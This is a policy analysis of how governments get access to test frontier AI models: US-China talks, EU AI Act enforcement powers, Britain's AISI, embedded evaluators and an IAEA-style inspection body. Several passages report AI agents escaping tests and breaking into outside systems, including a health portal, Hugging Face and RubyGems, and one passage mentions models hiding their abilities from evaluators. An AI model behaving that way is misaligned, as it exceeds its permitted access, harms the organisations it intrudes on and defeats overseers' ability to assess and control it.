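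The White House does not appear to have published its reasons for limiting the voluntary review of August 2026 to closed models, but there are good reasons to do so. Chinese developers would be very unlikely to give American agencies a model before release, so including open models would in practice burden only American developers. CNAS already complains that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers. Agencies can also test any open model after its release. And if open models are four to eight months behind closed ones, the agencies will usually have seen a dangerous ability in a closed model first.

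The case against the exemption is that nobody can recall an open model, so a review before release is most valuable for the models the framework leaves out. The months of warning help only if hospitals and software companies use them to fix their systems. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that a developer of open models can wait for some testing, although two weeks is about half the 30 days the June order allows.

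The exemption for open models is easy to defend for Chinese models, which the review could not have reached anyway, but much harder to defend for American ones. The NSA decides which models are capable enough to need a review, so if open models really are far behind, few would qualify and including them would add little work. If an American open model did qualify, the review would be the agencies' only chance to find a problem before anyone could download the model.

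## Testing talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese institutes would need the consent of the developers, and probably of both governments, to test unreleased models from each other's countries. Officials from the two countries have discussed AI risk on and off since 2024. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release. Neither government appears to have published any agreement that mentions testing.

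### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House included in its written account of the meeting. The Geneva group does not appear to have met again.

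The subject came up again in May 2026, when Donald Trump visited Xi in Beijing. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on "best practices" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, as Avcioglu reports in *US can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The White House published a fact sheet on the visit three days later. The Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal* summarizes its contents, from Boeing aircraft to beef, but does not mention an AI protocol.

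On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that export controls, one of China's complaints in Geneva, were not on the agenda for the AI discussion. Trump hosted Xi at the White House later that week, and the White House published what they had agreed late on 25 September.

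### One agreement with two names

The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. According to that passage, the two countries "established" a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. They also "agreed to establish" a channel for incidents. On this wording, the dialogue already existed in September, but the channel had been agreed and not yet set up.

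The White House did not say what counts as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The quoted passage doesn't mention testing, and "views on risks and benefits" could mean almost anything.

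In its own statement, the Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. In a statement carried by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording and did not promise to use it. Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" in November. Bessent himself had called the talks the "US-China AI dialogue" five days before the fact sheet was released.

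The name matters because people use "superintelligence" to mean different things. Researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than any human, and a dialogue about those would not cover any model now on sale. American officials clearly use the term for AI in general, so the negotiators probably understand each other, but they would still have to agree on what it means before they could write a testing procedure.

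American officials also set limits on the dialogue from the start. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". On the day the dialogue was announced, or soon after, Trump said of the technology, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If he meant it literally, he was ruling out giving Chinese testers any access to American models.

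### What officials said in November

Bessent made the clearest public statement on testing on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

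Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

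The next day, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that this understanding does not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. It therefore has a weaker written basis than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons.

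| Date in 2026 | Statement | Form | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | White House on the Washington summit | Published text | Not in the passage on AI |
| 26 September | Chinese government on the same summit | Published text | No reported mention |
| 10 November | Bessent before Shenzhen | One side's prepared remarks | Expected as a topic |
| 19 November | Chinese account of Shenzhen | Published text | No reported mention |
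| 20 November | Trump on "joint guardrails" | Spoken | No |
| 20 November | Bessent on military AI | Spoken | No |

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own account by 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and appears not to have published one since. Officials may have exchanged private papers on testing, but the only public evidence for an exchange of testing methods is one sentence by an American minister about something he expected to happen.

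### From exchanging methods to testing together

Suppose Bessent's exchange takes place, and each side describes how it tests models for hacking ability. Both would learn something, but neither could rely on the other's results until the two sides had taken five more steps.

1. Agree on definitions. One side might count a model as dangerous when it finds a serious software flaw, the other only when it takes over a whole network. They would need to decide whether one success in ten attempts is enough. They would also have to define "before release", which is less obvious than it sounds. When a developer puts a model online before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, an official could reasonably call either date the release.

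2. Match their protocols. Both sides would use the same tasks, tools, token limits, number of attempts and rules for grading. Even the friendly institutes in the Network's pilot found this hard. Rivals would do best to start with public benchmarks, since these give away nothing that either side doesn't already have.

3. Test the same open model in parallel. Each side would download an identical file and run it on its own computers. They could use one American model and one Chinese one, perhaps gpt-oss and GLM-5.2, so that neither country's product was the only one under examination. The purpose would be to find out whether the two teams get the same score, and if not, why.

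4. Exchange results. Each team could lodge a digital fingerprint of its results before seeing the other's, so that neither could adjust its score afterwards. They would probably begin with scores and leave the more sensitive transcripts for later. Once the two teams could reproduce each other's scores on open models, each government might start reporting results for its own country's closed ones. The other would then have some reason to trust the method, but would still have to take the tester's honesty on faith.

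5. Allow inspection. Somebody from outside would check that the closed model was the real one and that the test took place as described. Chatham House, a London think tank, concludes that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. Trump's remark about not opening up suggests that he would refuse too. A secure enclave would expose less, but only if both sides trusted the chips.

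There is no public sign that the talks have reached the first of these steps, or that the exchange of methods has happened. The two governments have not said what counts as an incident, though that should be easier to agree on than what counts as a dangerous capability.

The steps need not happen in order. CAISI and a Chinese institute could run the third step now without asking a developer, and their diplomats could negotiate definitions later, but the institutes have no instruction to do so. Finance and trade officials led the talks in New York, and neither country's testing institute has a visible part in them. It is also unclear which American agency would do the work. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing, that Trump's June order gives the government's early access no evaluative purpose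 beyond identifying which models are covered, and that its connection to CAISI's testing is unclear.

Scientists have made more progress on definitions than diplomats have. At a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, Chinese and Western researchers including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio proposed five "red lines". No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its makers and regulators about its ability to do any of these. The last is directly about evaluation, since a model that can hide its abilities makes every other test unreliable. Officials could start from this list, although testers would still have to set numerical thresholds for words such as "serious". Chinese law also offers some common ground.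 Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion in which participants noted that it uses the same broad categories as the international safety reports: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk.

### China's testing bodies and its proposed organisation

China has no single counterpart to AISI. CAICT tests models domestically, and the China AI Safety and Development Association has represented the country abroad alongside other national institutes since early 2025. The association is more a coalition of existing organisations, including CAICT, than a testing body with its own laboratory.

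At a UN technology summit in Geneva in July 2026, CAICT launched an initiative inviting organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and evaluation skills. Tanner and colleagues name no organisation that has accepted the invitation.

China's larger project is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for AI in Shanghai in July 2025, days after the Trump administration published a plan for American dominance in AI. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Cairns, *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*, 2025). President Xi Jinping promoted the new organisation at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, which Trump left before the leaders' sessions. By July 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters is planned for Shanghai.

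That is nearly three times the membership of the Network. But no Western country and few African countries have signed, and speakers at the July discussion dismissed the organisation as an exercise in appearances without clear commitments. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to build their own AI capacity and close what they call the "intelligence gap". Tanner and colleagues do not mention testing among its functions.

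As far as outsiders can tell, a second group of testing states is therefore not forming yet. One organisation could host such a group and an institute would like to lead it, but nobody has reported a joint test. The group would have one advantage, since its members could run CAICT's benchmarks on China's open-weight models without an invitation. Participants in the July discussion thought China had already done more for other countries' AI capacity through its open models than through diplomacy.

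The United States has also been gathering countries, but for a different purpose. Its Pax Silica initiative, which had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, concerns supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. After the government's hold on Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. Both powers are offering other countries technology, but neither currently offers them a role in testing. Some participants feared that the two groups together would make countries think even more in terms of two camps.

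### Can countries agree on priorities and still refuse access?

Chatham House describes cooperation on AI as "near impossible" now. The United States hosts the largest AI companies and sees no reason to bind them through a treaty when it could regulate them at home. China will not open its models to inspectors. International bodies cannot enforce anything, and governments know far less about the models than the companies do. A durable system of cooperation may therefore come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than coordinating.

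Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, sees much more cooperation. His Cambridge research project analysed 1,041 policy documents from bodies including the UN, NATO, the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. He found that these bodies had arrived at similar priorities, among them accountability for algorithms, data protection and security cooperation, although he had expected them to split along geopolitical lines. Their methods differ. For transparency, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials who authorise a system before use, while ASEAN wants people to be told when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov calls such arrangements functionally equivalent because both let people examine and correct a decision.

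Both findings can be true because Chatham House examines whether the two leading powers will accept enforceable limits, while Turbov examines what international bodies write in their policy documents. The United States and China both belong to APEC and the G20, so they are already part of much of the agreement he describes, but that agreement did not give testers from either country access to the other's laboratories.

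Agreement on priorities is very weak evidence that testers will get access to models. ASEAN can agree that AI should be accountable, but it has no unreleased frontier models to share and no power over the companies that have them. Turbov argues that such agreement lasts longer than negotiated deals, which can collapse when governments change. He may be right, but testers' access depends on a negotiated deal, as AISI found in September. He also argues that when politics blocks one route to cooperation, others stay open. This is true of sharing advice on AI in hospitals or farming, but a closed model has one owner and usually one government behind it, and no regional forum can bypass them.

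His idea of equivalence could still be useful to testers. Two governments might accept each other's evaluations without using identical methods, much as countries recognise each other's professional qualifications. They would first need evidence that the two evaluations detect the same dangers, and they could get some with few resources by testing the same open model in parallel. Shared priorities could also help countries test AI systems that are already in use, for example in hospitals. The developer's permission matters less for such tests.

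The record since September fits Chatham House's view better, though not perfectly. The United States and China restarted talks that the think tank had described as being at a standstill, and they did so without a catastrophe first. But the talks have produced no enforceable rule, and they followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. A pessimist could argue that these small crises led to what limited cooperation there has been.

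### The case against talking, and the case for warnings

Some critics think talks with a rival are dangerous. Evaluation methods might help the rival improve its own models, and a set of prompts that reliably draws out a model's best work would be useful for distillation. There is also suspicion that safety is a pretext. Trump told reporters in September that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to Al Bayan. China's foreign ministry called American appeals to slow down AI development "fear-mongering".

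Bessent drew the opposite conclusion from the same lead, saying in May that the United States could talk to China because it was ahead. But the lead may shrink. If American officials will talk only while their country is ahead, they may stop just as Chinese models become dangerous enough to make the talks worthwhile.

Other critics think the talks are merely empty, and they have plenty of evidence. KJZZ says Trump's November trip produced agreements to keep talking more than concrete changes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China's government opposed them. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that summits were unlikely to change the relationship substantively. Even on military AI, where the leaders reportedly agree, nobody has specified which decisions must stay with humans. Kitsch Liao of the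 Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations if those limits stay vague.

These objections apply less to the incident channel than to the rest of the agenda. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal. Had it broken into a Chinese ministry instead, officials in Beijing would have had to work out whether the United States was attacking them. Through the channel, an American official could have told them which company's agent it was, what network addresses it had used and when the company switched it off. The Chinese officials could have checked most of this against their own logs without seeing the model, trusting an American test score or sharing a secret.

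Chinese officials could not check the claim that the intrusion was an accident, and a spy agency might use the channel to disguise a real attack. But handing over the addresses makes the intrusion easier to find and stop, so an attacker would have little reason to do it. The greater weakness is that a government can only pass on what it knows. Developers have to notice that an agent has escaped and report it quickly, and an official has to decide that the escape is serious enough to call Beijing. Without an agreed definition of an incident, the two governments may set very different thresholds for calling, and one may read the other's silence as concealment.

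Participants in the July discussion had doubted that the UN would achieve much that autumn unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to an incident involving an open-weight model. The channel is close to what they had in mind, if it covers such incidents. Testers in both countries could learn from a warning what to look for in models they already have, but neither side would get a model to test from it. By the end of November, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working. Trump and Xi were expecting to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

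## Legal powers and other substitutes for foreign goodwill

Among the government bodies that test AI outside the United States and China, only the EU AI Office can legally require companies to give it access to frontier models, while Britain's AISI still needs their consent. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, against companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they have their headquarters.

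### The EU's powers, step by step

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, and other companies build it into their products. The Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable ones, which it calls models with systemic risk. These developers have to assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the Act divides the powers between the two. A case can go through six steps.

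1. The Commission requests documents under Article 91. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request has to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that a developer can also be fined for not answering.

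2. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its own tests and safeguards. This step is optional.

3. The Commission demands access to the model. The European Commission's *Article 92*, from its online edition of the Act, gives two grounds for an evaluation. One is to check compliance, but only if the documents were insufficient. The other is to investigate systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, so an alert is the usual trigger but not a strict condition. The AI Office has to consult the Board, where the member states sit. The Commission can then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is a connection that lets one program use another.

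4. The AI Office tests the model itself, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do it.

5. The Commission can tell the developer to reduce a risk. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as reported by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

6. The Commission can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is therefore €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

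The Act gives little detail about what access involves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, provides more. Access can include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose constraints that would "materially impede" the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds, so a developer cannot comply by supplying a model too slow to test.

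On paper, this gives the AI Office more access than any published voluntary agreement promises, including the model itself and, very probably, a version with reduced safeguards. The regulation does not mention such a version, but refusals would impede a capability test, and a tester with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of the tests. That would keep the test questions private without the secure enclave that Google DeepMind and Singapore used in their pilot, though the Commission would have to trust the developer to comply.

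The law is less useful for getting the other things a foreign tester needs. The Commission can interview a developer's staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). But an engineer answering an investigator will probably volunteer less than one helping a partner. The Act cannot make an intelligence service share what it knows about weapons. It also protects trade secrets, so the AI Office may be unable to publish much of what it learns about a model.

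If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can also order interim measures before it finishes an investigation, based only on an apparent infringement. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. In an ordinary case, the developer gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it can be fined.

### The code of practice

Most large developers have also accepted a duty to let outsiders test their models. They can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety and security chapter commits them to having qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

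*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The code doesn't guarantee a foreign government anything, because the developer chooses the evaluator. A company could satisfy it by using an American firm and never deal with AISI or the AI Office. But the code gives the AI Office a good reason to ask who tested the model and what they were allowed to see.

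### Europe's attempts to see Mythos

The Commission began asking about Mythos before it had any of these powers. By 11 May 2026 it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Regnier called the meetings good exchanges but could not say whether they would lead to access. He avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had formally requested the model.

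OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, without being pressed. The Commission had not decided who would use it, but named the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency and its own digital department as candidates. It also did not explain how it would keep the model secure. Anthropic might reasonably have wanted that explanation before handing over a more closely guarded model.

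Pressure for access also came from outside Brussels. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată* reports that Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have Mythos. Several American banks already had it, and he worried about both misuse and fair competition.

The approaching law may have encouraged OpenAI's offer, which came less than three months before enforcement began. But Anthropic faced the same law and did not make the same offer, so this is weak evidence either way.

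In September, Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had the next Mythos model, Mythos 5.1. If that was accurate, the AI Office still did not have it a month after gaining the legal power to demand models.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used Article 91 within weeks. Mondaq dates the Office's first formal requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In one group of requests, the Office asked recipients, including developers of some of the most advanced models, about security, independent external evaluation and how they monitor their models after release. It sent another group to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

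Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, says the requests were titled "Simple request for information". It is unclear how binding they were. Mondaq explains that under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer. Lawfare's account of the rules for general-purpose models does not mention this option.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said publicly that the AI Office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic received these requests after the AI Office found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests concerned two incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's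 agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. Virkkunen listed the same subjects as the August requests, so she was probably describing those and not a new round.

The AI Office does not appear to have announced a fine, a restriction or an evaluation under Article 92 by 2 December, 100 days after the earlier date for its first requests. Investigations of large companies often take much longer than 100 days, but a tester trying to warn about a new model has only weeks.

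Enforcement also depends on developers reporting their own failures. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI did not submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software.

Some of the delay may come from a shortage of people. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. AISI has about 100, though it has no rules to enforce. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and can hire outside experts, but the European Commission has to consider any contracts they had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible check on their independence, but it counts against many of the people who know the models best,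 because developers have paid them to test those models.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was weaker than he wanted. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and expertise. Benifei's explanation fits the record better, because the AI Office has so far used only the mildest of its powers.

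### Models that are not for sale in Europe

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He describes the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market. The Commission, however, says the duty to manage systemic risk applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

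The Commission's position is strongest when a developer plans to sell the model in Europe. The developer will need the European market within months, so it has a reason to cooperate even if its lawyers think the demand came too early. The Commission's position would be much harder to apply to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched only for American organisations.

The Commission might still argue that a company selling the safer version of a model in Europe has put the model itself on the European market, and ask for every version. Article 92 refers to a model, not to a particular version of it, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one underlying model with different safeguards. No court appears to have considered this argument, and Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU.

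The heaviest penalty, taking a model off the European market, also has no effect on a company that never put it there. Even where a recall works, it protects Europeans only from the risks of using the model themselves. A criminal in another country could still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon.

A developer that wanted to resist could withdraw a model or delay its European launch. Leaving Europe would be expensive, but a developer might lose less by holding back one model than by giving a regulator the weights. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points to an easier option, in which a company says it has shut down the model and is now using a different one. In each case, the AI Office might reduce the public's risk from one product, but it would not learn what the model can do.

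### Pressure from Washington

After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American firms and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times report, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

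There is no public evidence that American pressure has stopped the AI Office from demanding a model. But the Commission has not yet tried to demand one, and a formal demand for an American model's weights would provoke the United States much more than a letter asking for documents.

The US government could also block access directly. If the Commerce Department sent a developer another letter like the one of June 2026, the AI Office's testers would need a licence because they are foreign nationals. Without one, the developer would have to break American law to comply with European law. It would almost certainly obey the US government, which can prosecute its executives and reach its computers, and treat the EU's fine as a business expense.

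An informal request, like the one the White House made in September, by contrast has no legal force, so a company with a legal duty to the EU would have good grounds for refusing it. The European power cannot defeat an American order, but its most useful effect may be to force Washington to issue one openly, so that a court can review it.

### Should Britain have a power to compel access?

AISI cannot compel a developer to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that giving it that power would require legislation. The case for such legislation became stronger after the interruption in September.

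A British statute would give companies the same defence against informal pressure as the European one does, so refusing AISI would no longer be the easier choice.

Parliament could also use a statute to settle questions that the published memoranda leave open, such as how many days AISI gets to test a model before launch, whether it receives a version with reduced safeguards, and who decides what it publishes. AISI would then have less reason to worry that a developer might withhold its next model after an embarrassing report.

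Supporters of the present arrangement can argue that AISI might lose informal help from companies if it became an enforcer as well as a tester. A developer that expected a penalty might have its lawyers write its replies, and might stop telling AISI about problems it would otherwise have asked for help with.

They can also argue that the power would not reach far. A British court can give orders to Google DeepMind's London staff, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models and most of their engineers in the United States. Britain could make testing a condition of selling in the country, but its market is smaller than the EU's, and a developer might simply launch there later. Such a power might not have covered Mythos 5.1, the only model AISI is known to have missed, because it wasn't on sale in Britain.

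The EU's experience so far partly supports both cases. The AI Office has far greater powers than AISI but has published nothing comparable to AISI's results, which suggests that staff and good relations matter more than the right to demand a model. But the AI Office sent its requests because the companies had not volunteered enough information, even before anyone threatened them with a fine.

The two approaches can be combined. The EU law provides for dialogue first and compulsion later. Britain could keep AISI's agreements and give a separate regulator the power to compel access, to use only when an agreement failed. This would preserve much of the goodwill, but some would be lost because every developer would know that the regulator could step in. The power would help when a company was reluctant or when the White House had asked it to withhold access without ordering it to, but not against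 an American export control.

### Testing after release

The simplest substitute for early access is to test the version released to the public, which needs no agreement with the developer. This is too late to give a warning before launch, but it is still a good way to check a closed model's safeguards, because the tester faces the same obstacles as a criminal with an account. Except with open-weight models, this testing still depends on the US government, which showed with the June order that it can cut off foreign users.

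### Private and embedded evaluators

Many governments and companies now say they want independent evaluators. Experts at a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues generally agreed that testing needs a wider group of independent bodies than the national institutes. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies to launch the Paris Call for AI security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models. The signatories also agreed to base a common framework on the Network's work and to put non-sensitive results in a shared public repository.

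A repository of results in a standard format would help countries that cannot get the models. Officials in Ottawa could more easily compare a new model with the last one, or notice that nobody had tested it for a particular danger. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement includes no timetable and no penalties. Companies would presumably also have a say in which results count as sensitive.

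A developer that hires a private evaluator to find faults will often give it a model before release, along with reduced safeguards and technical help. The evaluator usually lacks the classified knowledge needed to judge a weapons test. Critics object to AISI's dependence on developers, and a private evaluator also depends on them for income. Washington can treat an evaluator in London as a foreign recipient, and a nationality rule like the June order could still exclude some of the staff of one in California.

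Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies would go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see a model while it was still in training, ask the engineers about an odd result the same day, and notice when the company ignored a warning. This would especially help with incidents like the summer's, which happened during internal testing, before any institute would normally have received the model.

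How much the pledges help other countries depends on who the evaluators are and whom they may tell. An evaluator who can speak to AISI or the AI Office might give a foreign government earlier warning than it gets now, but one who reports only to the company's board gives it nothing. A British official working inside Anthropic's offices would need the company's invitation and, under an order like the one in June, an American licence as well. Embedded evaluators would supply the most inputs of any of these routes, but they would also be among the easiest for the company or the US government to remove.

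### Verification and a wider role for AISI

Technical verification, for example with a secure enclave, gives people confidence in a result but does not give them access to the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to develop a research programme on verification with ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research. They also suggest work on identifying AI agents and tracing their actions. They think AISI is well placed to act as an honest broker because it has the technical staff and does not belong to either AI superpower. China may be harder to convince, because AISI works closely with American companies and British intelligence.

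Their main proposal is that AISI should do more for AI assurance, which means checking AI systems for the people who buy and use them. AISI could maintain its Inspect software as a standard tool for the industry and help define what a firm must be able to do before it checks AI in power grids or other critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify firms that met the standard. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that British assurance could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. The estimate is ambitious, since the sector now adds a little over £1 billion.

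This route depends least on foreign permission. A hospital that buys an AI system can refuse to sign until someone has tested it, and a supplier that wants the contract will usually cooperate. The tests would also cover things that AISI's attacks on simulated networks do not, such as how a model behaves with the hospital's own records. But the hospital has leverage only once there is something to buy, so the government would not learn through assurance that an unreleased model could break into that hospital from outside.

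It would also compete for the same engineers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's staff and say AISI should avoid becoming a research funder, although it already pays for outside research through its Alignment Project.

| Route | Model before release | Reduced safeguards | Developer's help | Can the US government block it for American models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | Disputed | Probably | Some, under compulsion | Yes, by export control |
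| Testing a closed model after release | No | No | No | Yes, by restricting foreign users |
| Testing an open model after release | No | Yes | No | Not once the weights are out |
| Private evaluators | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Usually | Yes, for foreign firms and staff |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, for foreign evaluators |
| Technical verification | If the developer loads the model | If the developer supplies it | Yes | Yes |
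| Wider assurance role | No | Rarely | If the buyer insists | Only by blocking the product |

AISI gets secret knowledge about weapons from British agencies, not through any of these routes, and would keep it even if every foreign company stopped cooperating.

### An inspection body for AI

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when models reach certain capabilities. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the text of the appeal, also asks companies for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for qualified evaluators. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose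 international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They represent half of the Network's ten members (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, and that the appeal is non-binding and creates no agency. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body within the UN. But according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, he left the form open so that nobody would reject the idea for that reason alone.

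Two years earlier, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) set out a more detailed plan. It proposed an International AI Agency with three tasks taken from the IAEA. The agency would develop safety standards, monitor whether companies and states follow them, and help more countries benefit from the technology. The third task gives states without frontier developers a reason to join.

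Belfield expects the agency to grow in five phases:

1. National institutes evaluate a new generation of frontier models.
2. The Network sets up ways to share data and test together.
3. Governments use international summits to agree on standards and on levels of risk.
4. Monitoring begins, first by comparing what companies publish with the rules and with independent findings, then by trying out remote checks that use cryptography.
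5. Inspectors carry out trial audits of data centres.

The first phase has happened, though not for every institute, and the Network's exercises are a modest start on the second. The Paris Call's common framework might become part of the third. Belfield thinks slow progress is normal. The IAEA's earliest rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but it now carries out intrusive inspections and has 178 member states.

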